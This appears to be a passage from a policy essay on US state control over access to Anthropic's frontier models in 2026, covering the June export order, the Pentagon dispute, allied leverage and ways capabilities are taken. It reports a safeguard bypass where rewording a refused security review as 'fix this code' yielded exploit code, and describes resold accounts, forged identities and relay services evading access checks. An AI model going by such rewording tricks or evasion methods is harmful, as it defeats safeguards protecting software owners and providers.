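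Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say over how others do, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also saw an advantage in being able to refuse governments that wanted AI for political repression. Such a refusal might well be right, but the company would be judging between governments. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large-scale security work like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic reviews every application to its highest tier with the United States government.

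## Who controls access: the company or its government

A company decides who may use its model only as long as its government allows this. In June 2026, the United States government overruled Anthropic on access to two models, and the company complied within hours, which suggests that the state controls access. But a separate dispute that began in February suggests that a company can still refuse the state if it is prepared to lose business. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon began removing the models from its systems.

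### The order of June 2026

An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the developer and the government would jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

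Lutnick had formally imposed only a licence requirement, but Anthropic had no licences that evening, so the effect was the same as a ban. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Anthropic could not reliably identify those users, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

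| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Available again to listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Wider access still under discussion with the government |

Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted after that. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick saying that neither model needed a licence any longer, but S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the government had only partially reversed the restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, says the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government before extending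 it to other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. A one-line update on 1 July said access to both models had been restored, without specifying who had Mythos 5. The accounts differ because the legal control had ended but Anthropic was still consulting the government about who should get the model.

It made little difference to a foreign bank waiting for Mythos 5 whether Anthropic needed a licence or had only agreed to ask the government first. Under the informal arrangement, Anthropic no longer risked prosecution, but such an arrangement is harder to challenge in court because there is no order for a judge to overturn.

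The 26 June list also avoided the problem that had caused the worldwide shutdown, because Anthropic only had to check whether an organisation's name was on it. A government could use such a list to reward one ally and pressure another by adding the first country's banks and leaving off the second's.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter of 12 June, and the two reported reasons are both in dispute.

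The better documented of the two is a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable.

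Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the company had seen only a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. However, it also said that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

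Jeffrey Kessler, the official who heads export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

Part of the disagreement is about what should justify a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling a model for what it adds to abilities already available elsewhere from controlling it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first standard. Under the second, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can do the same, but almost every frontier model would qualify for control. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models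 with comparable cyber abilities. That is hard to reconcile with either standard, unless officials believed that the bypass exposed something only Anthropic's models could do.

The other reported reason is that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Semafor reported a related concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China. This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company.

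Lutnick cited a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence, which fits a concern about China better than a concern about the bypass. However, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, which points more to the bypass. The filter doesn't restrict which companies can be customers, so if China was the main concern, the government probably obtained some other assurance.

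### From controlling weights to controlling access

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. The main exception was the control on closed models' weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. Kessler heads BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department. Weights are files that can be sent abroad, so they fit export law fairly easily. The rule did not cover people abroad who used a model whose weights stayed in the United States.

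The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. Rozenshtein and others describe the rule as rescinded from 2025, but BIS formally rescinded it only in an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on closed weights was therefore still formally in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he relied on other powers.

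He used an is-informed letter. Such letters skip the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Kessler told Congress that they also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign national in the world.

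Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis, which became public when Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities are some evidence of that risk, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner regardless of country.

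### Whether a reply from a model is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, and the model replies from a server in Virginia. Text crosses the border, but the model's weights stay on the server. To control this exchange, the Commerce Department has to show that Anthropic exported something the law covers.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to control, but a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers in the United States, not the programmer in Toronto. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein points out that the rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later.

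The government could argue instead that access to the running model is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count if it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also wrote in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

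Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked authority over remote access. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill still had not become law in November, when BIS claimed authority over remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether BIS has that authority.

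The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates the government's reply that access can amount to release because it allows distillation. It answers that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. This analogy is weaker the easier distillation is. Access would look much more like release if a few weeks of questions were enough to reproduce a dangerous ability than if the work took years.

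Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that the model's answer is itself the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might qualify, but one unrelated to controlled items would not. On this theory, the case for a total ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters reliably block dangerous answers. If they do, foreign users receive nothing that the government may control. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

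Other laws would have been an imperfect solution. The president's emergency economic powers cover more kinds of transaction, and the Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but they exempt "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for controlled models. Every developer would then know which models need a licence, but the government could no longer single one out.

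Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the Commerce Department's legal authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

These legal weaknesses gave Anthropic little protection at the time, because it had to obey immediately or risk prosecution, and courts take longer to act. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited almost four weeks for its first favourable ruling, longer than the 18 days the June order lasted. A government can therefore benefit considerably from using a power that a court might later reject.

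### What the government obtained

The new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 worse for some customers. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

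Only part of this resulted from pressure. Anthropic had let the government test models before release for nearly two years. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The clearest results of pressure were the company's agreement to consult the government before widening access to Mythos 5 and, if Sacks is right that Anthropic had first refused to fix the problem, the filter.

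To users, the order looked like a safety measure, since a better safeguard helped end it. It was also leverage over Anthropic, which had to satisfy the government to get its products back on the market.

OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, giving GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it handed over a list. The Next Web (2026) and Semafor say the government approved the partners, and The Next Web adds that it did so customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term and expected a wider release within weeks.

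This required no export order against OpenAI, which may have wanted to avoid one after seeing Anthropic lose its two newest models. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. Asked how the government could compel a laboratory to take part in a voluntary review, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review is still legally voluntary, but a developer that declines it has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

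### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

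The government based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. An internal Pentagon memorandum had given Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reported that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September.

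On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in defence work but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

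The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the special government version of Claude after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since they all train their models and most update them. Anthropic differed from the others in openly insisting on limits.

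On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

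Neither side had obtained what it wanted by then. The Pentagon gave up Anthropic's model rather than accept the company's limits on two uses, and Anthropic kept those limits although the Pentagon used its buying power and the designation against it. Removing Claude was due to take seven months from Hegseth's announcement, which gives some idea of how long a large organisation may need to stop depending on a model, even when its leaders are determined to.

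Anthropic gave way in June but not in February, probably because the demands and the consequences of refusing them were different. In June, it could accept a stricter filter and earlier government testing, and refusing would have kept its two newest models off the market everywhere. In February, the Pentagon wanted it to abandon restrictions that it had defended in public. It lost mainly defence-related business by refusing, although it warned that the wider damage could reach billions of dollars.

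### How far the state's control goes

There is a strong case that the government has the last word. The Commerce Secretary used a letter to take two models offline worldwide in an evening, although the company disagreed and the legal basis was doubtful. The government then used a second letter to choose which American organisations got one of them back. The Pentagon kept removing Claude even after a court in California ruled against the government.

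The government also has reasons to use this power sparingly. The organisations on its list of 26 June operated and defended critical infrastructure, so the country's own security suffered while Mythos 5 was off. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry, and allied governments were already complaining. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The two sides had settled their immediate dispute but not who should decide on the next model.

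Officials also worry about the government's own dependence on AI companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, a week later, the government made Anthropic do this to allied governments.

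The state depends on frontier developers as a group more than on any one of them. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic because it could go to another supplier. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to cooperate.

Stopping a service is the easiest thing for a government to order a company to do, and at first the government needs nothing more to gain leverage by withholding access. To put pressure on only one country, however, it needs the company's knowledge of its customers and the company's help in restoring service after a concession.

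A government would need even more cooperation to gain leverage by threatening to use the capability, because someone has to run the model against the target. Anthropic has shown that it will refuse some military uses even when refusing does it considerable harm. The government could turn to a more willing developer or use a copy already installed on its own systems. The company would find it harder to interfere with an installed copy, but that copy would fall behind the frontier unless the company kept supplying new versions.

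## Whether denied states have made concessions

In June 2026, Anthropic accepted new terms from the United States government to get two models back on the market. Foreign governments lost access to the same models on the same evening, but there is no public sign that Washington asked them for anything. The two events are different, although commentators have described both as leverage. A government can deny a capability without making a demand, and may gain safety or an advantage by doing so. It can also offer access as part of a larger bargain, but then it is hard to tell how much the access contributed. The clearest evidence of leverage by withholding would be a government demanding a concession in return for restoring access, and getting it. Establishing this would require showing that the target knew of the demand, that it changed its behaviour afterwards, and that access depended on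 the change.

| Target | Capability withheld | Holder | Known demand | Fallback | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mythos, April to September 2026 | Anthropic and the US government | None | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Negotiated, joined a US-led supply-chain group, refused to bargain over its laws |
| Australia | Mythos Preview for two months; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Anthropic and the US government | None | Other public models | Sought better access through the alliance |
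| United Kingdom | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June; Mythos 5.1 in September | Anthropic and the US government | None | Earlier Mythos models | Lobbied for a list of approved countries |
| Japan | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | US government | None | Other public models | No known concession |
| United Arab Emirates | Advanced AI chips, from 2023 | US government | Fewer ties with China | Chinese chips | Removed Chinese equipment, sold Chinese shareholdings |
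| China | Mythos, from April 2026 | Anthropic, with US government support | None | Its own models | Sought access, then drafted possible retaliation |

### Europe's five-month wait

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave access to Britain's AI Security Institute but not to the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent the following weeks asking for access. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported that Anthropic told the Commission the company needed the US government's permission. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed in late May to give the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but that the two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access.

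Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* mentions an open question about what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through the model. Anthropic might learn of weaknesses in those systems, so the Commission had its own reason to be careful. Some reports in June said ENISA already had access, but it had only been offered it. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

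It is hard to tell how much of the wait Washington caused. The June order was in force for only 18 days, but Business Standard reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after the government eased the restrictions. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. For a foreign government, the holder of the capability was therefore a company whose decisions Washington could veto.

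The EU had a good fallback in OpenAI's models while it waited for access to Mythos. OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that by September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. The EU's loss was therefore the difference between Mythos and OpenAI's models, which AISI's tests suggest was moderate. This fallback protected the EU much better against a refusal by Anthropic than against one by Washington, because Washington could have restricted OpenAI too.

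The EU made one apparent concession when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in early July that the EU and several European governments had joined the week before, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

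Joining Pax Silica doesn't seem to have secured access, although the timing suggests a link. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June for all countries, members and non-members alike, and ENISA still waited more than two months for Mythos 5. The group also predates Mythos. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the State Department launched it in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, to reduce members' dependence on suppliers that could put pressure on them. European governments had reason to want that anyway, because they relied on China for critical minerals.

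The European Commission publicly refused to negotiate over its regulation of technology companies, the area where Washington most wanted the EU to change. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU had begun to loosen its AI rules, but the Commission proposed delaying some of them in November 2025, well before Mythos existed. A later delay would therefore be poor evidence that losing access to a model had changed European law.

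By December, European ministers were asking for more say over AI rather than offering anything in exchange for access to it. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that several EU digital ministers called at a meeting for an international agreement on AI safety. Hungary had circulated proposals that included requiring frontier developers to host independent evaluators. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety was only for other parts of the world to deal with. The ministers' immediate concern was a new essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about slowing AI development.

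### Australia, Britain and Japan

Australia, a close military ally of the United States, waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* says that Anthropic had asked the US government whether it could admit more partners and was refused. Australian agencies could fall back on whatever other models were available to them, including public ones that were weaker at finding software flaws.

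Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called the June controls "teething problems" but said the country should "build some agency" in AI. The debate in Australia was about how to get better treatment from the United States. The United States Studies Centre recommended that Australia argue for priority access for trusted allies, or for tiers that would give national security agencies and vetted organisations the strongest models. The Strategist proposed investing in critical minerals and computing infrastructure so that other countries would need Australia too. It compared frontier models to American fighter aircraft. Australia could buy the F-35, but the United States has never exported the F-22, even to its closest allies.

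By November, Anthropic was considering Australia, along with a handful of other countries, as a site for data centres to train Claude, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. If Anthropic builds there, Australia would gain some leverage of its own, because it would have jurisdiction over part of the company's production. But Anthropic needs land and electricity regardless of what happens to Mythos, and neither side has linked the project to earlier access.

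Britain started from a better position because AISI could offer to test models. It tested the original Mythos for Anthropic, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic gets an outside check on its model, and AISI learns what the model can do. This exchange doesn't require Britain to change any policy.

The arrangement didn't guarantee access to later models. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard. After the June order, the United States Studies Centre reported that Britain was lobbying for a list of countries that would receive future models. In an interview with Axios about the American lead in AI, President Trump complained that Britain wasn't using its North Sea energy reserves. Making new drilling a condition of access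 to Mythos would have been a clear attempt at leverage by withholding, but he is not reported to have done so.

Japan belongs to the G7, whose leaders discussed access to the models on the sidelines of their June summit. On 16 June, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would not give the other members Anthropic's most advanced models. The reported reason was to protect the technology, which gives no indication of what Japan could do to get the models back.

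Australia and Japan signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025, then lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 six months later along with everyone else. In later bargaining, governments that had seen cooperative allies cut off had reason to think that a concession would not make their own access more secure. They therefore had little reason to offer one, however useful Mythos was.

Washington could correct this by publishing what a country or company has to do to qualify, but it had not made its standards clear by September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration were confused about its "trusted partner" programme for early access. Unclear criteria may make companies more anxious to please the administration, as OpenAI seemed to be in June. But unclear criteria are a poor way to get a particular policy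 from a foreign government, which has to persuade its own public that the concession will be worth it.

Governments may also make demands in private, especially of their allies, so officials may have linked access to trade, defence or regulation without saying so publicly. But where there is no public demand, an ally's later cooperation can't by itself count as a concession.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

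The clearest claim that Washington had leverage over its allies appears in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), published just before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Drawing on a Politico report, Stanciuc argued that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies could use the most advanced models. European allies wanted access for cyber defence, and only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been able to evaluate Mythos.

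Stanciuc's account describes an opportunity for leverage rather than its use. He expected almost nothing to be said about the subject at the official summit in Ankara, and he described allies as demanding access while building their own military AI. The US government had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models a week earlier. It could impose them again, but it had not stated what it wanted from allies in return for access.

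Promises of higher defence spending would not have been good evidence either. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members had agreed to aim to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035. Trump had pressed them for years to spend more, and they were worried about Russia. Attributing any part of such a promise to AI would require showing that a government offered more than it already intended to, and did so to get access to a model.

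### The Emirates' bargain over chips

The United Arab Emirates made a substantial concession, but mainly to get chips. In 2023, the United States extended its licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, partly because it feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. The main Emirati buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in other Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials wanted the group to reduce those ties.

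The Emirati AI company G42 made concessions. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. G42 also sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement that the US and Emirati governments supported. In May 2025, the two countries announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

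This case comes closest to meeting the test for leverage. G42 knew what American officials wanted, changed its behaviour and later received more of the restricted chips. Its alternative was poor, since Huawei's AI chips were less capable and Huawei struggled to make enough of them even for China. The United States could also deliver in stages and check at each one whether G42 was keeping its promises.

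However, chips were only part of the arrangement. The Emirates also gained American investment and a closer partnership with Washington, and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It may have valued that relationship enough to give up some of its ties with China even without a chip shortage. The bargain shows that access to AI hardware can help obtain a strategic concession, but nobody can say how much of the concession was due to that access.

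The rewards were also less certain than the concession. After G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers, the AI Diffusion Rule still set a cap on the Emirates' chip imports, though the Trump administration dropped the rule before the cap took effect. An Emirati official deciding in 2023 whether to give up Huawei equipment could not have predicted either decision.

The bargain over chips didn't protect the Emirates from the June 2026 order on models. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister responsible for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls rather than have them "imposed". A country with a large stock of American chips can still depend on an American company for the best model to run on them, and Washington can control chips and models separately.

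### China's request in Singapore

China did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but sought it. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* describes an April 2026 meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff on the sidelines to change the company's position and give Beijing access, but Anthropic refused.

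The request was not an official demand from the Chinese government, but American officials thought that Beijing had almost certainly approved and directed it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was unfamiliar with the exchange. The request alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. There is no report that China offered anything in return or that Washington considered asking for a concession.

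Washington had a good reason not to trade access for concessions. Former officials told reporters that their successors hoped companies would keep delaying China's access to advanced chips, giving American intelligence agencies time to use the new model to enter sensitive Chinese networks. If so, the United States wanted an advantage from exclusive use, which Chinese defenders with the same model could have reduced. A state with this aim would trade access only for a very large concession.

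China's later behaviour looks more like preparation for a dispute than an attempt to gain access through concessions. In August, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying them its normal uses. They were drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American developers, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Such sanctions would have little immediate effect on Anthropic because it doesn't operate in China. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which some had been reaching through foreign intermediaries.

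China moved towards restricting the release of its most powerful models, which American companies wanted. La Nación reported in May that industry officials were trying to persuade Beijing not to publish these models' weights, and that Chinese officials were sceptical. By July, MacCarthy saw China moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, and in August a social media account linked to Chinese state television proposed releasing future models in tiers by risk. But nobody had offered China access to Mythos in exchange. China also had its own reason for caution, since anyone, including the United States, could use a powerful published model to attack Chinese networks.

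*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to an AI dialogue, which was due to meet by November. Fear of Mythos may well have made Beijing more interested in talking. The Business Times says China wanted a "win-win" approach to AI talks before the leaders met, but it attributes this to a wish to preserve the warm atmosphere before President Xi Jinping's visit.

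The talks also had other origins. AI and cybersecurity were prominent on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and MacCarthy was already writing about an upcoming dialogue in mid-July. Washington wanted to discuss AI risks too, so China's agreement to take part was not obviously a concession. VOA lists warnings about safety problems, methods of testing models and ways to manage misuse as the subjects of the November talks, but does not list access to American models.

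The results were modest. In mid-November, an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents was still not operating. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Xi had made a similar but narrower commitment with President Biden in 2024, when both said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Mythos did not exist then, so being denied access to it can't explain why Xi was willing to make that kind of promise.

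### What denial cost the holder

Anthropic stood to lose a lot from a long foreign cut-off, since it says 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States. That figure doesn't show how much money the June order put at risk, because it measures use rather than revenue and leaves out sales to businesses. The immediate damage was probably limited, because the company's other models stayed online and many customers could move to an older Claude model without changing suppliers.

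Predictions that customers would leave are easier to find than counts of how many did. In an October analysis, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho reported that the government's actions against Anthropic that year had made contractors cautious but had also prompted a surge in public use of Claude. Their analysis covers both the Pentagon dispute and the export controls, so it can't isolate the effect of the June order. It suggests that a public dispute with the government may attract some customers while making others wary.

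Security work suffered more directly. According to the United States Studies Centre, cybersecurity leaders urged the government to lift the controls because the controls took the best models away from the people who protect software. Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, the research behind the alleged bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. According to CEPA, researchers had given several models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, so they asked the models to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair.

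The White House called the order a "last resort" and said it had acted on concerns from a highly credible partner, later identified as Amazon. If officials thought the bypass would let hackers use Fable 5's full abilities, a short interruption could have been justified even without any foreign concession. If the danger was immediate, they also had little time to design a narrower measure. Anthropic disputes this account, saying it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and that the government never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

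Washington also made one of its own foreign-policy aims harder to achieve. The State Department had told American embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. MacCarthy argues that those countries will now be harder to persuade to give up Chinese models entirely, since they could lose access to American ones overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments may turn to Chinese suppliers. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that could gain if governments move away from American suppliers, told Axios that governments were planning to join Pax Silica and work with American companies where possible, but to "build around what we can't".

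## How a controlled capability is copied or stolen

A customer that loses access to a model, or never had it, can build an alternative, give in to the demands attached to access, or take the capability without permission. The easiest way to take it is to use the model through someone else's account, which works until the provider closes the account. Distillation takes more work but gives the taker a partial copy that the provider can't switch off. Stealing the weights is hardest but gives the taker the whole model, provided it has enough computing power to run it. All three give the customer a better alternative to giving in, so they reduce how much whoever controls access can demand.

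### False and resold accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but many people there use it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on a ChinaTalk profile of the businesses that make this possible. These businesses open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and take payment through Chinese systems. If a provider asks for identity documents, they forge them or, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Relay services called "transfer stations" then pass on customers' requests and hide where they came from. The customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies.

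Access through these services costs 70–90% less than the official price. The sellers collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several users, and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Some cheat customers by charging for a frontier model and sending the requests to a cheaper one.

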